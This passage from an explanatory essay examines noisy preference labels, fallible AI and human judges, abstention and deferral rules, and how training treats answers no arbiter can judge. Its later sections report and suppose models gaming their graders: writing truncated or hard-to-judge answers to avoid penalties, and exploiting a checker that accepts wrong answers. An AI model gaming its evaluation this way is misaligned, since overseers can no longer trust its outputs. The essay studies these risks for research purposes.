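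Wang and colleagues propose another loss, UDPO, which predicts how often the noisy labels will favour A instead of trying to cancel the flips. Given enough data, it settles at the same gap as rDPO, but it handles a label that strongly contradicts the model differently. With an assumed flip rate of 10% and a gap of 5 in favour of the other answer, such a label produces a gradient of 0.05 on the gap, compared with 0.99 under plain DPO. This protects the model from stray errors, but it also means that a confidently wrong model learns little from a correct label.

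They also prove that overestimating the noise rate does no harm with UDPO. The proof assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better, so complete certainty is the right result. For the pair in the table, an assumed rate of 20% would again produce an unlimited gap.

All these corrections also rely on the noise being the right kind. Im and Li distinguish random flips from uncertainty, where raters are more likely to choose the worse answer when the two are close in quality. In their model of uncertainty, the true gap shrinks by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, gaps of 4 and 1 look like 2 and 0.5. rDPO with a noise rate of 10% would turn these into 3.7 and 0.63. That repairs most of the damage to the strong preference but little of the damage to the weak one.

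Giving less weight to doubtful pairs doesn't correct the gap either. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the correction depends on the ratio of the weight on labels for A to the weight on labels for B. In the example, votes for A would need to count almost twice as much as votes for B to restore the clean gap. To set those weights, the developer would have to know which answer people really prefer.

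### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, first with the labels as collected, which have only natural noise, and then with noise injected by flipping 20% or 40% of those labels at random. GPT-5 judged each trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B.

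| Loss | HH-RLHF, as collected | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | TL;DR, as collected | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |

Label smoothing barely helped, which fits the theory. The debiased loss scored 15 to 21 points higher than DPO under heavy injected noise, so it can correct for randomly flipped labels.

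The gains on natural noise are harder to interpret. On TL;DR as collected, rDPO beat DPO by almost 14 points, but so did IPO, a loss that pulls every gap towards a fixed target and makes no assumption about wrong labels. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fixing some other weakness of DPO. With only the natural noise in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, rDPO gained 6.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.0 with a Qwen model of the same size.

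The debiased loss was also less reliable for training separate reward models. On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, it raised the average win rate for Llama-3.2-3B only from 75.5% to 75.7%. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the win rate by 5.3 points with Llama and raised it by 9.6 points with Qwen.

Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each existing method. A developer who chooses the assumed noise rate this way needs a judge to compare the resulting models. The correction then depends on another final judge, and any systematic error in that judge's verdicts will influence the choice.

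### When more than one rating is reasonable

The disagreements discussed so far come from errors or from differences between people, but one person can also find two ratings reasonable. A rater asked whether "nice job, genius" is toxic might say it depends on whether the speaker was being sarcastic. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to choose one, and the record doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

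Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choices with response sets, in which a rater selects every rating that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover the response sets unless the instructions specify how to choose whenever more than one rating could reasonably apply.

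A soft label doesn't restore the missing information. Suppose ten raters split 5–5 on whether a comment is toxic. Five may think only "yes" is reasonable and five only "no", or all ten may accept both answers and pick one at random. The soft label is 0.5 in both cases. But a moderator who wants to remove any comment that most raters think could reasonably be called toxic would remove this one only in the second case.

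Forcing a single gold label can also lead developers to choose the wrong automatic judge. Suppose a person and a model both rate "yes" and "no" as reasonable answers to whether a text is toxic, but when each must pick one, the person picks "no" and the model picks "yes". The comparison counts the model's answer as an error. It counts a second model's "no" as correct, even if that model rated only "no" as reasonable and so matched the person's judgment less closely.

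Guerdan and colleagues tested this with commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers measured agreement with forced choices. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. In the conference version, with nine models, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

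These figures depend on simulated human response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers varied how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range from the models' own behaviour, which differed widely. For fluency, estimates ran from 10% to 53% across models. The experiment shows that choosing a judge can go badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real raters.

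Using vote shares to compare human and model ratings led to almost as good a choice as using response sets, as long as the simulated raters who chose the negative option would have accepted the positive one less than about 20–30% of the time. Majority labels did worse even below that level. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. For existing forced-choice data, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on about 100 items recovered most of the loss.

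### When every arbiter makes the same mistake

Suppose five engineers review the function that counts working days, and all of them miss its error with public holidays that fall on weekends. The vote share for "correct" is 1.0, so the soft label is identical to the hard one and gives no sign that the function needs another review.

If each engineer independently missed 10% of faults, all five would miss the same one only once in 100,000 faulty functions. But if 5% of faulty functions contain a fault that all five overlook, the rate is at least one in 20. Vote shares can reveal errors that divide the arbiters, but not errors they all make, because those produce unanimous votes. For the TikTok comments described earlier, split votes were a useful warning, but the expert also disagreed with a few of the unanimous labels.

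The debiased loss makes shared mistakes worse. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer to a medical question because it sounds more reassuring. With an assumed noise rate of 10%, rDPO treats part of the correct minority as noise and trains the model towards a 75% preference for the wrong answer. If all the raters are wrong, it widens the gap in favour of the wrong answer without limit. Label smoothing limits the damage from shared errors by keeping the gap below 2.20, although it does the least to repair random ones.

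Wang and colleagues extend their theory to noise that varies between questions by assuming an error rate at least as high as the highest rate on any question. But the rate must stay below 50% on every question. In the medical example it is 70%, so no permitted setting would correct the label.

### Letting a model relabel the data

Another option is to let a model decide which labels to believe. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this gradually during training. Let p be the current model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and R the estimated reliability of the person who chose it. The new soft label is

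w = p × R / [p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − R)].

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8, w is 0.8 when the model gives each answer an equal chance of being better (p = 0.5). If the model gives the recorded winner only a 10% chance, w falls to 0.31, and training favours the answer the annotator rejected. The method also updates each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, so annotators who often disagree with the model get lower reliability scores.

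This is close to the Dawid-Skene method, with the model in training as an additional judge. It works well if the annotators are usually wrong when the model disagrees with them. But if the model consistently makes the same mistake, the method can overrule the annotators who would have corrected it and then rate them as less reliable because they disagreed. Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds the annotators' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already matches the true preferences. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by up to 7.0 points. It also improved results on MultiPref, a dataset with natural disagreement among several real annotators.

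Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went further and reversed labels. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, with no injected noise, then flipped every label the reward model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (about 40,000) and 20% in TL;DR. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO separately on the original and flipped labels, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each result with the model before preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

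Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, but another explanation is that the flips made the labels agree with patterns a reward model could learn, which would make them easier for another model to learn too. Claude may also share some of the reward model's preferences.

The larger problem is that the researchers then used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all their experiments, so the reward model replaced the human raters as the judge whose decisions nobody reviews. In their main proposal, GPT-4o labels most pairs and people label only the ones it probably got wrong. They report that on HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and that the final model beat one trained on "fully human-annotated" data by 58.1% to 55.7%. But the model that scored 55.7% was trained on the flipped labels,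 and the accuracy figures also measure agreement with those labels.

Even a successful relabelling can make the remaining errors more harmful. Suppose 60% of the flipped labels in HH-RLHF had been wrong. Flipping would correct 15% of the dataset's labels and spoil another 10%, so the error rate would fall by five percentage points. But many of the corrected errors may have been random slips, whereas the new ones all follow from what one reward model learned. If it learned to favour long answers, for example, the spoiled labels would consistently reward length, and a model trained on them could exploit that. A win rate doesn't measure how many flips were right, but an expert could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of the flipped pairs without seeing either label.

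## Whether it helps to let the final arbiter abstain

A soft label records the final arbiter's doubt, but the model still trains on the case. If the arbiter abstains, the case gets no label, so a possible mistake never enters the dataset. But the dataset also loses a label that would often have been right.

Wu and Sarwate trace the idea of declining to decide to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the arbiter has a probability p of being right about a case, a verdict costs 1 − p on average. Chow's rule is to abstain when

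1 − p > c.

If a wrong label for a function costs $50 and a missing one costs $10, c is 0.2. The engineer should abstain on any function where the chance of a mistake is above 20%.

### Doubt has to track error

Chow's rule requires the probability of a mistake on each case, but the arbiter has only a sense of doubt, which may predict mistakes poorly. Suppose an arbiter labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and the developer then lets the arbiter abstain on the 200 most doubtful. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, 40 remain among 800 labels, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If they contain only 20 of the errors, 80 remain among 800 labels, so the developer loses 180 correct labels and the error rate is still 10%.

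With c at 0.2, the 200 abstentions count as much as 40 wrong labels. The total loss falls from 100 to 80 if the arbiter would have mislabeled 60 of those cases, and rises to 120 if it would have mislabeled 20. Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining labels only if the doubtful cases have a higher error rate than the rest, and it lowers the total loss only if their error rate is above c.

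Disagreement within a human panel can help identify doubtful labels. For the TikTok comments described earlier, leaving out those the crowdworkers disagreed on would have cut their error rate from 11.7% to 3.7%, assuming the expert was always right. It would also have removed about a third of the labels, most of them correct. A single arbiter has no votes to compare, so it must use its confidence to decide when to abstain, and that confidence can be high even when the verdict is wrong.

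Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how well doubt predicts error in panels of 5 to 17 language models. The table shows the majority verdict's error rate on all cases and on the half left after the panel abstains on the riskiest half. One measure of risk is how evenly the votes split. The other is SCUR, a score that also uses the judges' stated probabilities and, on three of the benchmarks, how much these change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions.

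| Benchmark | Wrong, all cases | Wrong, half with the least divided votes | Wrong, half with the lowest SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

Divided votes predict errors well on MMLU. On LLMEval², however, abstaining on the half of cases with the most divided votes barely changes the error rate, though each run tested only 40 cases.

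When a panel is unanimously wrong, its votes show no sign of uncertainty. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge preferred answer A, although the human label was B. SCUR still ranked the case among the riskiest because the judges' probabilities shifted unusually far when the order of the answers was swapped. But this kind of check catches a mistake only if changing the presentation affects the judgment. For example, showing engineers the functions in a different order won't reveal a bug that they all overlook whatever the order.

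### Sending the case to a fallible expert

An abstention doesn't have to be the end of a case. The developer can pass it to an expert, who then becomes the final arbiter for it. Let p_J be the probability that the current judge is right about the case, p_E the probability that the expert is right, and c the cost of asking, again measured in wrong labels. Keeping the case costs 1 − p_J on average, and passing it on costs 1 − p_E + c. The judge should therefore defer only if

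p_E − p_J > c.

If the expert is perfect, p_E is 1 and the condition becomes 1 − p_J > c, which is Chow's rule. A designer who has a system escalate on the judge's doubt alone therefore assumes that the expert is perfect, or at least equally reliable on every case.

In the cascade from JEV to GPT-6, GPT-6's error rate on the escalated cases was 25.0%, against 32.3% for JEV. Asking GPT-6 about these cases is therefore worthwhile only if a query costs less than 7.3% of the cost of a wrong label. A developer who assumed GPT-6 was infallible would pay up to 32.3% of that cost, more than four times as much.

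The same applies to the 200 doubtful cases, which contain 60 errors. If a perfect expert reviews them, the dataset keeps all 1,000 labels and its error rate falls from 10% to 4%. If the expert is right on 85% of the doubtful cases, the error rate falls only to 7%. If the expert is right on 70% of them, the error rate stays at 10%, even though the developer has paid for 200 reviews.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an RLHF system in which a reward model compares pairs of answers and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger language model, which the researchers assume gives reliable feedback. They report that DeepSeek-R1, one such judge, is right 78.9% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 46.6% for a leading reward model. Consulting the judge is clearly worthwhile, but about one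 in five of its verdicts on these hard comparisons is still wrong. The system escalates pairs that differ from the reward model's training data, rather than pairs that are close calls between people's preferences, because a better judge can't remove a real difference in taste.

When several experts are available, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected error plus fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system buy information for the expert, which is worthwhile if it reduces the expected error by more than the fee for the information. This could matter a lot for human arbiters, since the volunteers in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues judged better when they had more information.

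### Experts who drift and answers worth correcting

The expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% late in the morning. The deferral rule stays the same, but p_E depends on when the expert sees the case.

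Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates the expert's current accuracy from the pattern in its training data and from whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with a standard deferral system that ignores time.

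The system needs correct answers to learn the pattern, and a final arbiter's cases come without correct answers. Once trained, the system lost at most 0.36 points when the researchers withheld all feedback, but only because the expert kept following the familiar pattern. If an arbiter performed unusually badly one day, a developer would need to have mixed in cases with known answers to notice it.

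An inaccurate expert can still be useful if its errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts temperatures that are too high. Adopting its forecasts might be worse than not asking, but subtracting the bias makes them valuable. The paper's algorithm learns a correction for each expert and asks when the corrected answer is likely to reduce the error by more than the fee. On four test datasets, it had lower total costs than seven methods that adopt the expert's answer unchanged.

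For right-or-wrong verdicts, the simplest correction would be to reverse an arbiter's verdicts on any type of question where J is negative. The algorithm receives the true outcome after every prediction, as a weather forecaster does the next day, but an engineer who misjudges a function may never find out. A developer would therefore have to learn the correction from seeded or re-reviewed cases.

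### Dropped cases are mostly hard cases

If no expert labels the cases the arbiter abstains on, they drop out of the dataset, which then underrepresents hard questions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions are hard, and the arbiter abstains on 180 hard questions and 20 easy ones. Hard questions then make up 15% of the labelled data instead of 30%. The remaining labels may be more accurate, but a model trained on them gets little training signal on the questions where oversight is weakest. The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* abstained on 44.3% of pairs, and people agreed least on those pairs.

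The clearest measurement of this selection effect comes from evaluation, not training. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines what happens when a language model replaces native speakers in checking the items of a grammar test. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Some items have bad labels, so the creators of such tests usually ask native speakers to check them.

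The study used 348 English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, for which every individual human judgment is public. Its main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair unless the supposedly acceptable sentence scored higher. The study then tested ten open language models on all the pairs. Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on flagged pairs than on the others. Removing all flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged.

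Most of the pairs the filter removed were good. In the French set, it removed 426 pairs, and native speakers supported the label on 341 of them. It also kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels the speakers did not support. A developer who used the filtered test would therefore overestimate the models' knowledge of grammar, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Part of the effect is ordinary difficulty, since pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. The larger gap for Gemini suggests that it also shares weaknesses with the models under test. Rejecting a label is not quite the same as abstaining. Filtering training data in this way would remove the same pairs. Those may be the examples a model most needs, but this is an inference, since Tang and Qu didn't train models on the filtered pairs.

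### What a training run rewards when an answer has no label

When a developer trains on a fixed dataset, the arbiter's abstentions can't change the answers in it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training, so it may learn to write ones that no one can judge, depending on how the developer treats answers the arbiter abstains on.

Suppose GRPO compares eight answers to one question. Two are right, four are wrong, and the arbiter abstains on the other two. The table gives each answer's advantage under four treatments. In the last row, a more expensive review finds one of the two unjudged answers right and the other wrong.

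| Treatment of the unjudged answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unjudged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Give a neutral reward of 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Count them as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Send them to costlier review | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 or −0.77 |

Dropping the unjudged answers can teach a model to write answers that can't be judged. Unjudged answers have zero advantage and wrong answers have a negative one, so a model that can't find the right answer does better if nobody can judge what it writes. As training makes wrong answers less likely, some of their probability moves to the unjudged ones. In a simple model with one adjustable score for each kind of answer, unjudged answers become more common whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, as they usually do on hard questions.

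Experiments on arbiters who abstain during training are scarce. The closest evidence comes from answers that reach a length limit before their conclusion, which leaves the checker with nothing to check. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares ways of treating these truncated answers in a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the researchers left them out of training, the finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The researchers call this an apparent form of reward hacking. When they counted truncated answers as wrong instead, overall accuracy kept rising. The models trained in these two ways were equally accurate on a mathematics competition when given about 32,000 tokens, so leaving out truncated answers had no lasting benefit.

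Other experiments with length limits had more mixed results. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that dropping truncated answers helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 tokens the models trained this way tended to write longer answers. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), penalising truncated answers can add a lot of noise to training, but it gave better results and more concise answers in the last stage. In *PAEC* (2026), truncated answers could not reliably earn a reward, and their share fell from about a tenth.

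A model can avoid truncation by writing less, but it can't always make a difficult answer easy to judge. If the arbiter abstains because the question is hard, counting the answer as wrong punishes right answers too. The model may then learn to give answers that are easy to check instead of better ones that are harder to check.

Dropping a few answers can improve training when the judges are unreliable. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with two language models as judges. They gave an answer zero advantage if the judges' ratings were far apart. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 0.307 to 0.347. Training with the better of the two judges alone gave 0.338.

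The benefit depended on the share of answers dropped. On a smaller set of test questions, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The dip at 2% is hard to explain unless chance differences between training runs are large. Liu and colleagues also warn that the dropped answers may include some where one judge correctly noticed a danger and the other missed it.

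Giving unjudgeable answers a neutral reward creates a stronger incentive to write them than dropping them does. If the reward is 0.5, the model gains from writing an unjudgeable answer whenever its chance of approval is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for a model that may say "I don't know", with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the penalty is λ instead of 1, the threshold becomes λ / (1 + λ), which *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also uses. This is Chow's rule again, except that the model in training makes the choice.

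A trained model may not apply the threshold question by question. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. When the penalty for wrong answers was below a critical level, it almost never did. When the penalty was four times that level, it answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. An honest "I don't know" is easy to recognise, but if the safe option were an answer too convoluted to judge, the model might come to choose it just as consistently. No one seems to have tested this.

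Comparing answers with one another removes the bonus on hard questions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares every pair of an agent's attempts at a task and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An attempt that ties with all the others scores the group's average, so its advantage is zero however hard the task is, though it still does better than an attempt that loses.

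Of the four treatments, only more intensive review can reward a right answer and penalise a wrong one when the arbiter can't tell them apart. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that it's impossible to tell from a checker's own records which accepted answers are wrong, because the records would look the same if all of them were right. They trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors, 95.2% were right.

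These audits covered answers that the checker had accepted, not abstentions, but they suggest that a reviewer doesn't have to see every case. A developer who can review only a quarter of the abstentions should choose them at random. A wrong answer that the arbiter couldn't judge then has a one-in-four chance of a penalty. If the reviewer takes only the easiest quarter, the model can still escape the penalty by making its answers harder to judge. The share of abstentions, which can be measured without an answer key, is also worth tracking during training because a rise may mean the model is learning to do this.

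Review takes time, and the model may have stopped giving that kind of answer before the verdict arrives. The experiment also assumed that audits reveal the truth. A human expert who gets a case the arbiter couldn't judge may well be wrong too, and nobody reviews the expert's verdict.
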